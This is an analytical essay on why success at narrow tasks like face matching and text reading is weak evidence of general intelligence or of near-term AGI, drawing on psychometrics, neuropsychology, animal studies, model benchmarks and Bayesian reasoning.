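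These objections to the programs of 2018 were sound, and most described specific failures that anyone could check, but they were a poor guide to how long the remaining problems would last. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, said that extracting the meaning of a text in a rich sense was still unsolved. Less than six years later, general-purpose language models were writing competent short essays, and they now handle Merity's example of a hard question, the difference between a car filled with petrol and a car filled with oranges. A reader in 2018 who concluded from the experts' comments that reading machines were decades away would have been more wrong than one who believed the press releases.

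### From one skill to many

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) explains that when people learn a machine has performed a task, they think of what else a person who could do that task could do, and credit the machine with the same general competence. Brooks uses "competence" for this wider set of abilities, whereas Firestone uses it for the knowledge behind a particular performance.

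Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) summarises Brooks's example of a photograph of people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who can say what the picture shows also knows a good deal about weather, people and games, but the image-labelling programs of 2017 lacked this knowledge. Similarly, a strong human chess player would probably still play well under slightly different rules, but a chess program might fail.

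An earlier essay, *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015), describes a program that correctly labels a picture as a baby with a stuffed toy. Brooks argues that the program might give the same label to a grotesque collage of baby parts, because it cannot check whether the eyes and feet are in possible positions. The program would also be useless for telling a robot how to pick up the baby.

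Inferring general ability from success at one task is reasonable when the subject is a person. A police officer who can match faces can also notice a pregnancy, which mattered in Porcha Woodruff's case. Users of a face matcher may wrongly assume that someone or something has checked for such details.

People may also wrongly assume that a machine that does one part of a job can do the rest. Davis, writing for the OECD, gives the example of search engines, which could store and retrieve web pages on a scale no person could match but were far worse than people at judging whether a page answered a particular question.

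Brooks's account explains the mistake well, but it does not show how narrow a particular system is, so someone still has to test that. A general-purpose model of 2026 can label the Frisbee photograph and then answer questions about the weather, the players and the rules. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks applies the argument to language models too, writing that they "cannot reason at all" and that people who think otherwise are overestimating them. This looks wrong now that language models produce original mathematical proofs. An observer who has learned to distrust impressive performances can miss real competence.

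### The AI effect

When a machine succeeds at a task that seemed to need intelligence, people often decide that the task never needed it, a habit known as the AI effect. *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a cycle in which someone proposes a test with no obvious mechanical solution, and someone else writes a program that passes it. Once people understand how the program works, they conclude that the test did not require intelligence and start looking for a better one.

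People are sometimes right to change their minds in this way, as they were about chess after Deep Blue. *Toward Better AI Milestones* also explains why passing a test often shows less than people expected. Chess was a convenient substitute for reasoning, and the bar exam for practising law, because both are self-contained and easy to score. But a self-contained test is also easier to pass with a method that doesn't work on other tasks.

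The AI effect becomes an error when people dismiss each success separately and never consider them together. Suppose a sceptic names ten tasks that would show intelligence. If ten unrelated programs each do one, the sceptic can dismiss all ten and miss little. But if a single model does all ten, the sceptic can still dismiss each success by saying that the model has read thousands of law books or practised on similar puzzles. Each remark may be true, but the sceptic has ignored the range of tasks that one model can do.

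Reactions to the Turing test show how far expectations have moved. A machine passes if a human judge, exchanging text with it and with a person, can't reliably tell which is which. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed in 2025 and barely made the news. In it, Deni Ellis Béchard quotes a friend who thinks that most people in 1995 would have called the AI of 2025 humanlike, or even superhuman. Nobody can test this, and people in 1995 might have changed their minds after using the systems for a week. Still, they would probably have treated GPT-4.5's result as an arrival, and in 2025 it passed almost unnoticed.

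Moving standards also cause a practical problem. Under an agreement Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025, an expert panel must verify any claim by OpenAI that it has reached AGI, and some of Microsoft's rights depend on the panel's decision. The panel would have to choose one point in a gradual process, using a concept whose meaning has shifted with each advance.

The AI effect can be built into a measurement. *Toward Better AI Milestones* considers tracking the share of open requests on public software projects that an AI system could complete. But people would use AI to complete the requests it could handle, leaving only those it couldn't, so the score would stay near zero however capable the systems became. David Glazer, who commented on the proposal, suggested counting how many of the completed requests AI had done without help.

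## Does skill at one perception task go with other abilities?

Brooks describes how people credit a machine with more ability than it has shown. They are relying on the fact that people who are good at one task tend to be good at others. Psychologists have measured these correlations, and face recognition is unusually weakly correlated with other abilities. Even in a person, a high face recognition score is weak evidence of skill at reasoning or vocabulary.

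### The general factor in people

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Researchers have since found the same pattern across nearly all mental tests, even ones as different as choosing synonyms and imagining how a folded sheet of paper will look when opened. They measure it with the correlation coefficient, which is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they have no such relationship. Squaring the coefficient gives the share of variation that two tests have in common, so tests with a correlation of 0.5 share 25% of their variation.

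The general factor, usually written g, is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of this correlation. In the simplest model, a person's score on a test is

score = λ · g + s.

Psychologists express the test score and the general factor, g, in standard deviations above or below the average. The loading, λ, is how closely the score follows g, and s is everything else that affects the score, including luck and skills that only this test requires. The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. If a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 and a paper-folding test has a loading of 0.7, their scores should correlate at 0.56.

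According to Walker, Palermo and Gignac (2025), in *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication*, g explains about half of the variation in test scores if the sample covers the full range of ability. This factor summarises differences between people but does not show that one thing in the brain produces them.

### How weakly face recognition follows it

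The most widely used measure is the Cambridge Face Memory Test. Participants study six unfamiliar faces from several angles, then repeatedly pick a studied face from a set of three.

Wilmer, Germine and colleagues gave the test to twins in *Human face recognition ability is specific and highly heritable* (2010). Scores correlated at 0.70 between identical twins and 0.29 between fraternal twins. *What can individual differences reveal about face processing?* reports samples of 164 identical and 125 fraternal pairs. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so a gap this large suggests that genes explain most of the resemblance.

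Face memory scores were only weakly related to other abilities. Wilmer, Germine and Nakayama (2014), in *Face recognition*, report that face memory shared 3% of its variation with memory for word pairs in 3,003 people, and 7% with memory for abstract art in 4,475 people. The average correlation between face memory and IQ was 0.01.

Scores on the Cambridge test correlated at 0.60 with a test of comparing faces side by side and at 0.52 with a test of naming celebrities. Scores that were mostly luck would not correlate this strongly, so the test evidently measures something stable about how well people deal with faces. Its weak correlations with other abilities therefore don't seem to be the result of a bad test.

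Test designers had seen this result earlier and treated it as a fault. In the late 1920s, the George Washington Social Intelligence Test included a face-recognition section, and critics rejected the whole test partly because its sections correlated poorly with one another. Designers added a face section to the Wechsler Memory Scale, a standard memory test, in 1997 and removed it in the next edition after similar complaints. If designers routinely drop sections that don't correlate with the rest, the remaining tests will make the general factor look more general than it is.

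However, the evidence for the IQ figure of 0.01 is weak. It averages three studies with only 259 people in total, based on the sample sizes in *Recognition of facial expression and identity in part reflects a common ability* (Connolly, Young and Lewis, 2018). With so few people, the true correlation could easily be 0.1 higher. For *Genetic specificity of face recognition* (2015), Nicholas Shakeshaft and Robert Plomin tested more than 2,000 British twins aged 18 and 19. Face memory correlated at 0.16 with general ability and at 0.29 with recognition of other objects, according to Medical Xpress' *Study bolsters the special status of the brain's face recognition ability* (2015). Genes accounted for 61% of the variation in face scores, and most of that genetic influence was unique to faces. But the study measured general ability with only a vocabulary test and a set of abstract puzzles, which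 may not have covered it fully, according to The Psychologist.

Gilles Gignac and colleagues got a higher estimate in 2016. *The association between intelligence and face processing abilities* (Walker, Palermo and colleagues, 2023) pooled the available studies.

| Study | People | Face task | Correlation with general intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palermo and colleagues, 2013 | 80 | Memory | −0.01 |
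| Shakeshaft and Plomin, 2015 | 718 | Memory | 0.16 |
| Gignac and colleagues, 2016 | 211 | Memory | 0.34 |
| Walker and colleagues, 2023 | 9,062 (23 samples) | Memory | 0.26 |
| Walker and colleagues, 2023 | 2,528 (11 samples) | Comparing visible faces | 0.42 |
| Walker and colleagues, 2025 | 253 | Memory | 0.31 |

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers treat measurement error. Luck in either test lowers the correlation between them, and researchers can estimate what it would be without the luck:

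corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

In the 2025 study, face memory correlated at 0.21 with paper folding. Both tests had a reliability of 0.83, so the correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.21 / 0.83, or about 0.25. The highest estimates in the table all come from methods that make this kind of correction. In the pooled data, studies with better intelligence tests found stronger correlations between intelligence and face memory.

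The choice of task makes a larger difference. Border officers and face-matching programs compare two images side by side, and people's skill at this correlates with intelligence more strongly than their memory for faces does. The well-known near-zero correlations are all for face memory, so they understate how closely face matching is related to other abilities.

Even a correlation of 0.42 is loose. People two standard deviations above average at comparing faces (about the 98th percentile) would have an average general intelligence 0.42 × 2 = 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, or about the 80th percentile. With a correlation of 0.16, their average would be only about the 63rd percentile.

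These figures describe how people differ from one another. Even the person with the lowest score in any of these studies could hold a conversation, cook a meal and learn a new game. A weak correlation means that skill with faces is a poor guide to which of two people is more intelligent. Both people still have general intelligence in the sense that matters for AGI, which we can't assume of a machine.

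### Losing one ability and keeping the rest

Some people have severe trouble recognizing faces, a condition called prosopagnosia. It can follow brain damage or be present from childhood without any known injury. The neurologist Oliver Sacks had it all his life and wrote many successful books.

Developmental prosopagnosia affects about 2% to 3% of adults, according to Walker and colleagues. That figure partly reflects the definition, because clinicians usually diagnose the condition in people who score at least about two standard deviations below average on a face-memory test, and in any bell-shaped distribution about 2% of people score that low. The condition runs in families. *Familial Transmission of Developmental Prosopagnosia* describes five adult siblings, three of whom met the criteria, and a pair of identical twins, both of whom met them. None of the seven showed difficulty with objects.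 Cases limited to faces may be unusual, though. Joanna Geskin and Marlene Behrmann reviewed the published cases in 2018 and found that most people who had taken adequate tests had some trouble with objects as well.

In 1997 Morris Moscovitch and colleagues described a man with the opposite pattern. After a head injury, C.K. could barely recognize everyday objects and had great difficulty reading, but he recognized faces normally. His case alone could mean that faces are just easier to recognize, but that wouldn't explain people who lose face recognition and can still recognize objects. Together, the two kinds of case suggest that the brain at least partly separates face recognition from object recognition, the two skills that machines are now famous for.

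People can also be good at reading words aloud but poor at understanding them. Children with hyperlexia, many of whom are autistic, read printed words aloud years earlier than other children but often understand much less of what they read. Someone who only heard them read would overestimate their understanding, much as people overestimate a program that transcribes a page perfectly.

### Fodor's modules

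The philosopher Jerry Fodor offered an explanation for such patterns in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He proposed that we perceive through modules, which are fast, automatic systems that each handle one kind of input and cannot use most of what the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing inwards and the other outwards. They still look unequal to someone who has measured them, because the visual system has no access to the result. Fodor suggested that face recognition might be one such module.

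Fodor contrasted modules with central systems, which decide what to believe and what to do. Central systems can use anything a person knows, as when a detective solves a murder by remembering something about tides. Fodor thought that scientists were making good progress on modules and almost none on central systems, and he doubted that progress on modules would lead to progress on central systems. If he was right, a machine that matches faces reproduces a part of the mind that works without general intelligence even in people.

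The theory explains prosopagnosia and the weak correlations, but it does not predict correlations of exactly zero. Eyesight, health or willingness to concentrate on a dull test could affect every module, and might produce some of the 0.42.

Reading poses a more serious difficulty for Fodor's view that modules are largely innate. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have built a reading module, yet a stroke can take away a person's ability to read while leaving them able to write. The brain must therefore be able to develop specialized machinery for a task through practice. Isabel Gauthier and colleagues argued in 2000 that the same might be true of faces. They found that the brain region known for its response to faces also responded more strongly to birds in bird experts and to cars in car experts. Other researchers dispute the size of that effect, but it leaves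 open the possibility that separate machinery for faces comes from a lifetime of looking at them.

### Pigeons, bees and fish

If recognizing human faces required innate machinery for the purpose, animals that never evolved it should fail. Researchers have tried several species.

In 1976 Michael Morgan and colleagues trained pigeons to peck at the letter A and not at the figure 2, using many typefaces. The birds then chose correctly in typefaces they had never seen. The study is titled "Pigeons learn the concept of an 'A'", but a bird could have passed the test by learning only to avoid the curve at the top of a 2. To meet Hofstadter's standard, the birds would also have had to reject H, R and everything else that isn't an A.

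Pigeons can do well on tasks that people find hard. In 2015 Richard Levenson and colleagues rewarded pigeons for correctly sorting microscope images of breast tissue into benign and cancerous. The birds' accuracy rose from chance to about 85% within roughly two weeks, and it was nearly as high on new images. Combining the choices of four birds raised accuracy to about 99%. On a harder task, judging suspicious masses in mammograms, the birds memorised the training images and failed on new ones.

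Adrian Dyer and colleagues (2005) trained honeybees with pictures from a standard test of human face recognition. A bee got sugar solution for landing at the target face and a bitter liquid for landing at a similar one. In later trials without rewards, the bees chose the target over the distractor more than 80% of the time, and they still preferred it when the distractor was new. Turning the pictures upside down made the bees much worse at recognizing the target, as it does people. A honeybee's brain has about a million neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

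Archerfish hunt by spitting jets of water at insects above the surface, so Cait Newport and colleagues (2016) taught them to spit at faces on a screen. Each fish learned one face and then had to choose it when it was paired with each of 44 others. At their best, the fish averaged 81% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second experiment, the researchers used 18 faces and removed differences in colour, brightness and head shape, and the fish averaged 86%.

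A bee or fish that recognizes a particular photograph has learned a pattern, which is much easier than matching two different photographs of one person, the task that passport officers struggle with. A 2018 follow-up by Newport and colleagues partly answered this objection, since archerfish could still pick out a learned face when the head was turned. The samples were small, and an adult human would hardly ever get such choices wrong. These studies show that recognizing a learned face requires neither innate face machinery nor anything like human intelligence, but they don't show that animals can match faces at a human level.

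The animals are still much more general than a face matcher. The bee that learned a face also finds its way home, remembers which flowers are worth visiting and tells other bees where they are. It learned the face after brief training, using abilities it also uses for other tasks, whereas FaceNet needed more than 100 million images. By Chollet's measure, the bee's 80% may show more intelligence than FaceNet's result.

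### Networks that learn faces, objects or both

Artificial networks allow a cleaner test, because researchers can choose what each one learns. Katharina Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained separate copies of one convolutional network design, one to name faces and another to name kinds of object. They then used each network's activations to try to tell one new face from another and one new kind of object from another. Each network did poorly on the category it had not been trained on. The networks had the same design and training procedure, so the narrowness came from the training data and the task.

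Dobs and colleagues trained another copy of the network on both tasks at once, and it did about as well on each as the specialists did. Switching off the filters that mattered most for faces badly impaired face recognition and affected object recognition much less. Switching off the filters that mattered most for objects did the reverse. The two tasks shared the early filters, but in later stages the network had largely divided into a part for faces and a part for objects, although the researchers hadn't designed it to.

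The network developed something like modules without starting with any, which is relevant to Fodor's theory. The network trained on both tasks has a wider range than either specialist, but its skill with faces does little to improve its skill with objects. A system can therefore become more general, in the sense of having a wider range, by collecting separate skills. An observer who saw it gain one more skill in this way could predict little about what it will be able to do next.

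### Face networks against general-purpose models

If face matching depended mainly on general ability, the general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026 should be good at it. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) gave 27 openly available models pairs of cropped photographs and asked, yes or no, whether each pair showed the same person.

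| | Labeled Faces in the Wild | AgeDB-30 (photographs decades apart) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten of the 27 models | 48% to 53% | 48% to 52% |
| Best general-purpose model overall, Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.28% | 66.03% |
| Face network | 99.83% | 98.28% |

On the 6,000 pairs of Labeled Faces in the Wild, guessing would produce about 3,000 errors. Qwen2-VL-7B made about 403, and the face network made about 10. The untrained online workers who set the human baseline made about 148.

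Larger models did not reliably score higher. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 89.5% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, while the 32-billion-parameter version scored 79.3%. Extra training on faces raised the score of one model, InternVL3-8B, from 87.9% to 90.7%, still far below the face network's score.

The yes-or-no format put the general models at a disadvantage, because a tester can choose the best threshold for a face network but not for a model that answers only yes or no. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2026) removed this disadvantage by asking for the likelihood of a match from 0 to 100. They also made the task harder by pairing ordinary photographs with infrared or thermal images. A network adapted to those cameras beat every general model. But on thermal images, a small general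 model, Qwen3-VL-4B, had a lower error by one measure than a face network trained only on ordinary photographs. The face network was still better at a false match rate of 1%.

Both studies used only open models, in the 2025 study because the licences on the photographs ruled out commercial ones. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial model, GPT-4o, on 200 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild. The researchers chose half of these pairs because AdaFace, a leading face network, had got them wrong. GPT-4o was right on all 200 when asked a neutral question. When the researchers gave it AdaFace's verdict and asked it to explain why the verdict was true, it was right on only 16 of the 100 pairs that AdaFace had got wrong.

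GPT-4o's perfect score shows that general-purpose models can do better than the open models did. It doesn't show that GPT-4o is better than AdaFace, because the researchers chose the pairs based on AdaFace's failures, not GPT-4o's. The test also had only 200 pairs, so GPT-4o's true error rate could be as high as 1.5%, about nine times AdaFace's rate on the full benchmark. GPT-4o may also have recognized some of the faces, since the photographs show public figures.

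### Loose crops and combined scores

Sony and colleagues also compared face networks with general image models such as OpenCLIP, which learns by matching pictures to captions. They cropped the same photographs in two ways and measured how many same-person pairs each model accepted when it was limited to wrongly accepting one in 10,000 different-person pairs.

| | Tight crop | Loose crop, with background |
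|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (face network) | 98.9% | 32.9% |
| AdaFace (face network) | 99.1% | 77.3% |
| OpenCLIP (general) | 65.0% | 81.7% |

The loose crop keeps everything in the tight crop and adds hair, shoulders and background, so a person would find it at least as easy. The face networks had trained on tight crops, and their accuracy fell sharply on the loose ones. ArcFace, which had been nearly perfect, missed two thirds of the pairs.

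OpenCLIP may have improved because it matched settings as well as people, as the online workers did when they couldn't see the faces. But another general model, BLIP2, fell from 78.9% to 41.9% on the loose crop.

Combining the two kinds of program helped most where the face networks were weakest. On IJB-B, a hard collection, at a rate of one false match in a million, the face network AdaFace accepted 72.6% of same-person pairs and the general model BLIP2 accepted 55.5%. Adding their similarity scores raised the figure to 83.3%. On an easier collection, the same combination improved on AdaFace by less than two points. As with examiners and algorithms, the gain suggests that the two programs make different mistakes, and that the general model has learned something useful that the face network has not.

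### Reading programs against general-purpose models

The result is similar for printed text. PP-OCRv6, which the Chinese company Baidu released in 2026, has 34.5 million weights. The paper *PP-OCRv6* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with much larger general-purpose models on Baidu's own test of reading short pieces of text. The table gives the overall accuracy and three of the 15 categories.

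| | Overall | Printed English | Handwritten English | Handwritten Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP-OCRv6 | 83.2% | 94.1% | 67.8% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.9% | 86.2% | 73.2% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.4% | 90.5% | 73.0% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.2% | 82.2% | 56.9% | 19.2% |

Qwen3-VL-235B has about 6,800 times as many weights as PP-OCRv6. Baidu chose the test images and had already worked on the same kinds of text, such as tyre markings and digital displays, so the overall lead probably overstates how much better PP-OCRv6 is. The handwriting results are harder to explain that way. Two general models beat PP-OCRv6 on English handwriting, perhaps because they could guess an unclear word from the words around it. All the general models did worse than PP-OCRv6 on Chinese handwriting, so knowing a language evidently isn't enough to read its handwriting.

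Being good at predicting text can even make a model worse at reading it, because the model can sometimes add words that the writer would plausibly have written but didn't. On a separate test of whether programs invent text that isn't in the image, 93.2% of PP-OCRv6's answers and 78.0% of GPT-5.5's contained no invented text.

Duan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-OCR Technical Report*, found a comparable split with a reading model of 0.9 billion weights. The model scored 94.6 to Gemini 3 Pro's 90.3 at converting whole pages on OmniDocBench, a benchmark with many faulty labels. But it scored 86.1 to Gemini's 94.5 at extracting information from handwritten forms, which requires working out what the handwriting means as well as copying it.

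General models had been ahead of most specialists on PureDocBench, the test that includes photographs of printed pages. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba, lists eight general models and 13 specialists. The best general model, Qwen3.8-Max, scored 80.6 overall and beat every specialist except OvisOCR3, which scored 82.3 with only 0.8 billion weights.

OvisOCR3 is hard to classify, however. Its developers started from a small general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and trained it further on documents, with five larger models as teachers. This training raised its score from 41.5 to 65.9 on a broad English test of reading and reasoning about images of text. The general model provided a starting point that a network trained from scratch on page images would lack. OvisOCR3 is a specialist, but it also translates, reads charts and answers questions. On the same English test, it scored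 87.7 at finding relations between pieces of information on a page but only 34.6 at mathematical calculation.

These comparisons count against a simple link between general ability and perception in either direction. Programs that can do nothing else still lead on tightly cropped faces and clean print, where more general models are often worse. The general models do best when the image is missing information, such as when a word is unclear.

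### The general factor in general-purpose models

However, general-purpose models that score well on one task tend to score well on others, and the correlation is stronger than it is in people. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of dozens of open language models on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. A single dimension accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores, and three dimensions for about 97%. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed 591 language models on 12 tests and found that the scores correlated positively and yielded a general factor, on which larger models tended to score higher.

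The research group Epoch AI reported in 2025 that scores on newer benchmarks were also well correlated, even between different subjects.

The formula used for people can also roughly predict a model's score on one test from its score on another. If one dimension explains 80% of the variation and every test correlates equally with it, each loading is √0.8, or about 0.89, and any two tests correlate at about 0.8. A model two standard deviations above average on one test should then average 1.6 above on another, which is about the 95th percentile among models. For a person who scores equally high at comparing faces, the predicted percentile for general intelligence was the 80th.

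No such correlation can be calculated for a narrow system such as a face matcher, because it cannot take a programming test. Doubling its training data could improve its matching without bringing it any closer to writing a program. A general-purpose model uses the same weights for both tasks, and more computing power, more varied data or a better training procedure tends to improve many of its abilities at once. If an unfamiliar general-purpose model gets a high mathematics score, it is reasonable to expect it to write decent code too.

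That expectation weakens among models of similar quality. Suppose ten models have general abilities of 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and luck or special training moves each test score up or down by as much as 10 points. Across all ten, scores on two tests will correlate strongly. Among three models at 95, 97 and 100, those shifts can produce any order. The samples in these studies ranged from very weak models to strong ones, which raises the correlations. Psychologists have the opposite problem when they test only university students, whose scores vary too little to show the full correlation.

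It is also weaker for perception. Ruan and colleagues used only text. Epoch AI found a second dimension in its data that separated models good at working as agents from models good at vision and mathematics. It named this dimension "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were the clearest examples of the first group. A model could therefore be strong overall but mediocre with images.

The PureDocBench results probably include a case where skill at one perception task doesn't go with other abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.2, the lowest of the eight general models in Alibaba's comparison. Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on one well-equipped computer, scored 77.6. Few people would expect Qwen3.8-27B to beat GPT-5.6 Sol at programming or research.

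When a model is trained for a particular test, its score no longer indicates its other abilities. OvisOCR3 outscored Qwen3.8-Max at reading pages because its developers had trained it for documents, which doesn't show that it is the more capable model. Interpreting a general-purpose model's high perception score therefore requires knowing whether its developers trained it specially for that task. If they did, the score should be interpreted much like a narrow system's.

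## How much should one success change the estimate that AGI is near?

A narrow system's high score on one task is weak evidence about its other abilities. Forecasters also use such scores to estimate how soon AGI will arrive. Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate.

### Bayes' rule

Let "near" mean that AGI arrives within ten years, and "far" that it does not. After a milestone, the probability of "near" is

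P(near | milestone) = P(near) × P(milestone | near) / P(milestone).

The vertical bar means "given". P(near) is the prior, meaning the estimate before the milestone. P(milestone) is the overall chance of the milestone, counting both the cases where AGI is near and those where it is far.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster starts with a 10% estimate that AGI is near. She gives programs a 95% chance of beating people at matching faces if AGI is near and an 80% chance if it is far. Imagine 1,000 possible worlds, with AGI near in 100 of them and far in the other 900. Programs beat people at matching faces in 95 of the near worlds and 720 of the far ones. Once this happens, 815 worlds remain possible and AGI is near in 95 of them, so her estimate rises from 10% to about 11.7%.

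Suppose that a single system passes a broad test of tasks its developers could not have prepared for. She gives this a probability of 0.60 if AGI is near and 0.05 if it is far. That leaves 60 near worlds and 45 far ones, so her estimate rises to about 57%.

| | Probability if near | Probability if far | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after success | Estimate after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
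| Face milestone | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Broad test | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 57% | 4.5% |

The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. Multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds, so odds of 1 to 9 become 1.19 to 9 after the face milestone and 12 to 9 after the broad test. The face milestone has a ratio close to 1 because the forecaster expected it whether or not AGI was near, so it changes her estimate very little.

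In this example, failure to match faces would have been more informative than success. Matching faces is close to a necessary condition for AGI, though people with prosopagnosia have general intelligence without it. A field that could not build a face matcher after decades of trying would probably be a long way from AGI, but building one doesn't show that AGI is near.

### How likely was the milestone anyway?

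Forecasters can disagree most about the 0.80, the chance that machines would match faces this well even if AGI were far away. If the forecaster lowers it to 0.50 and keeps everything else the same, the milestone raises her estimate to 17%. Her estimate rises to 35% if she uses 0.20, and to 68% if she uses 0.05.

It was once reasonable to think a program was unlikely to match people at perception. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily play draughts like an adult, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was "difficult or impossible". Someone who agreed with Moravec and then heard nothing about the field until 2014 should have found the face-recognition results very surprising. People who had followed the field had less reason for surprise. They should have revised their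 estimates gradually as scores rose over the years, which left little to revise when a program exceeded the human score.

The name of a benchmark can also make success without general intelligence seem less likely than it was. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised programmers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND", which he called wishful mnemonics. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something. Mitchell applies this criticism to benchmarks, including the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). The programs of 2018 found the answer to a question in a paragraph known to contain it. A program seems much more likely to do that without general intelligence than to beat people at "question answering", which seems to require it.

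### The chess argument

Experts badly underestimated the chance that a champion chess program would appear while AGI was still far away. Chollet quotes a 1973 paper by Allen Newell, a pioneer of AI and cognitive psychology, which lists what chess was known to involve: reasoning, search, complex perception and memory, planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Researchers assumed that a champion program would need all of these. Someone who began with a 10% estimate that AGI was near might have given such a program a 5% chance of appearing if AGI was far away and a 95% chance if it was near. Deep Blue's win in 1997 should then have raised their estimate to 68%.

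Newell's list was a reasonable description of how people play. A person with those general abilities can learn chess and many other things. Chollet objects that skill at chess doesn't imply those general abilities, because "there is no clear path from the specific to the general". Deep Blue needed few of the abilities on the list. It examined up to about 200 million positions a second and scored them with rules its builders had tuned for chess.

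The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, made a similar mistake, though he was pessimistic about chess programs. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he pointed out that a good player notices a promising area of the board before calculating any moves. He called this "zeroing in" and argued that programs would fail at games where they needed it to keep the number of positions manageable. Like Newell, who was hopeful about chess programs, Dreyfus took the human way of playing as a guide to what the game demands.

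After Deep Blue's win, most researchers corrected the 5% and left their estimate of AGI roughly where it was. They had good reason to, because the evidence included how the program won, and a win by massive search is about as likely with AGI far away as with AGI near. A program that had learned the game from a few books and some practice would have been much stronger evidence that AGI was near. In other cases, changing a probability after the event can be a way of avoiding an unwelcome conclusion, and the AI effect sometimes works like that.

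Chollet goes further and argues that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new skills. In his view, the intelligence behind a chess program belongs to its engineers, and the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. Demonstrating intelligence is a stricter standard than Bayes' rule requires for raising an estimate, so a score can fall well short of demonstrating general ability and still make it somewhat more probable.

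### A score as a measurement

A similar calculation applies to a single system and its general ability. The model has the same form as the one psychologists use for people:

score = L × general ability + noise.

L is the loading, here between 0 and 1. The score and the ability are again measured in standard deviations. If the noise is independent of ability and the quantities follow bell curves, the best estimate of general ability is L times the score.

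About one test-taker in 740 would score at least 3 units above average. If L is 0.2, a score of 3 raises the estimate of general ability by only 0.6 and leaves it almost as uncertain as before the test, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.2²), or 0.98. If L is 0.9, the same score raises the estimate by 2.7 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.44.

Researchers can measure L in people, and for face tests it seems to be modest. Using the same value for a face matcher would be a mistake, even if it were high, because L describes a population whose members acquired their skill in broadly similar ways. Hardly anyone spends years preparing for one particular test, so differences in people's scores partly reflect more general abilities. As Chollet points out, designers of intelligence tests assume that people have not practised the tasks, which is hard to enforce for machines.

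In the 1960s, Thomas Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles of a kind found in intelligence tests. People who do well on such puzzles are usually good at other reasoning too. But Evans had worked out how to solve the puzzles himself and written his method into the program, so its success was better evidence of his intelligence than of its own.

Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness. He would expect people's results in running, swimming and sit-ups to correlate, which would produce a general factor of fitness. A fast sprinter is therefore probably a better swimmer than average. A motorcycle is faster than any sprinter, but the correlation among humans gives no reason to expect that it can swim.

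The model can allow for special preparation with one more term, T:

score = L × general ability + T + noise.

If L is 0.9 and preparation for the test (T) contributed 2.5 of the 3 units, only the remaining 0.5 is evidence of general ability, and the estimate rises by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 instead of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Nobody knows T exactly, but it may account for nearly the whole score, because the developers of a face matcher choose the network, the loss and the photographs to make T as large as they can.

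### Which successes people hear about

The AI successes that reach the news are an unrepresentative sample of the tasks people can do, because researchers tend to attempt, and therefore solve, tasks with clear answers and plentiful data first. Chollet suggests that AI has succeeded mainly at narrow tasks because only there could researchers define the goal precisely and measure progress towards it. Every pair of photographs in a face benchmark has a right answer, and the web supplies millions more photographs for training, but there is no similar set of right answers for calming a frightened patient or running a school.

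Suppose that researchers are working on 20 tasks, and that in a given period machines have a 30% chance of mastering each one if AGI is near and a 10% chance if it is far, independently of the others. If a forecaster picks one task in advance and machines master it, the likelihood ratio is 3, which raises the forecaster's estimate that AGI is near from 10% to 25%.

Most people don't pick a task in advance but hear about whichever one AI succeeds at, so a success that looks impressive by itself may have been almost certain to turn up somewhere. The chance that AI succeeds at one or more of the 20 tasks is 99.9% if AGI is near and 88% if it is far. The ratio of these chances is only 1.14, which raises the estimate to 11.2%.

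Counting the failures can reverse the conclusion. Suppose AI succeeds at two of the 20 tasks and fails at 18. The forecaster would have expected about six successes if AGI was near and two if it was far, so the full record should lower her estimate that AGI is near from 10% to about 1%. Someone who read only the two announcements of success would probably have raised their estimate.

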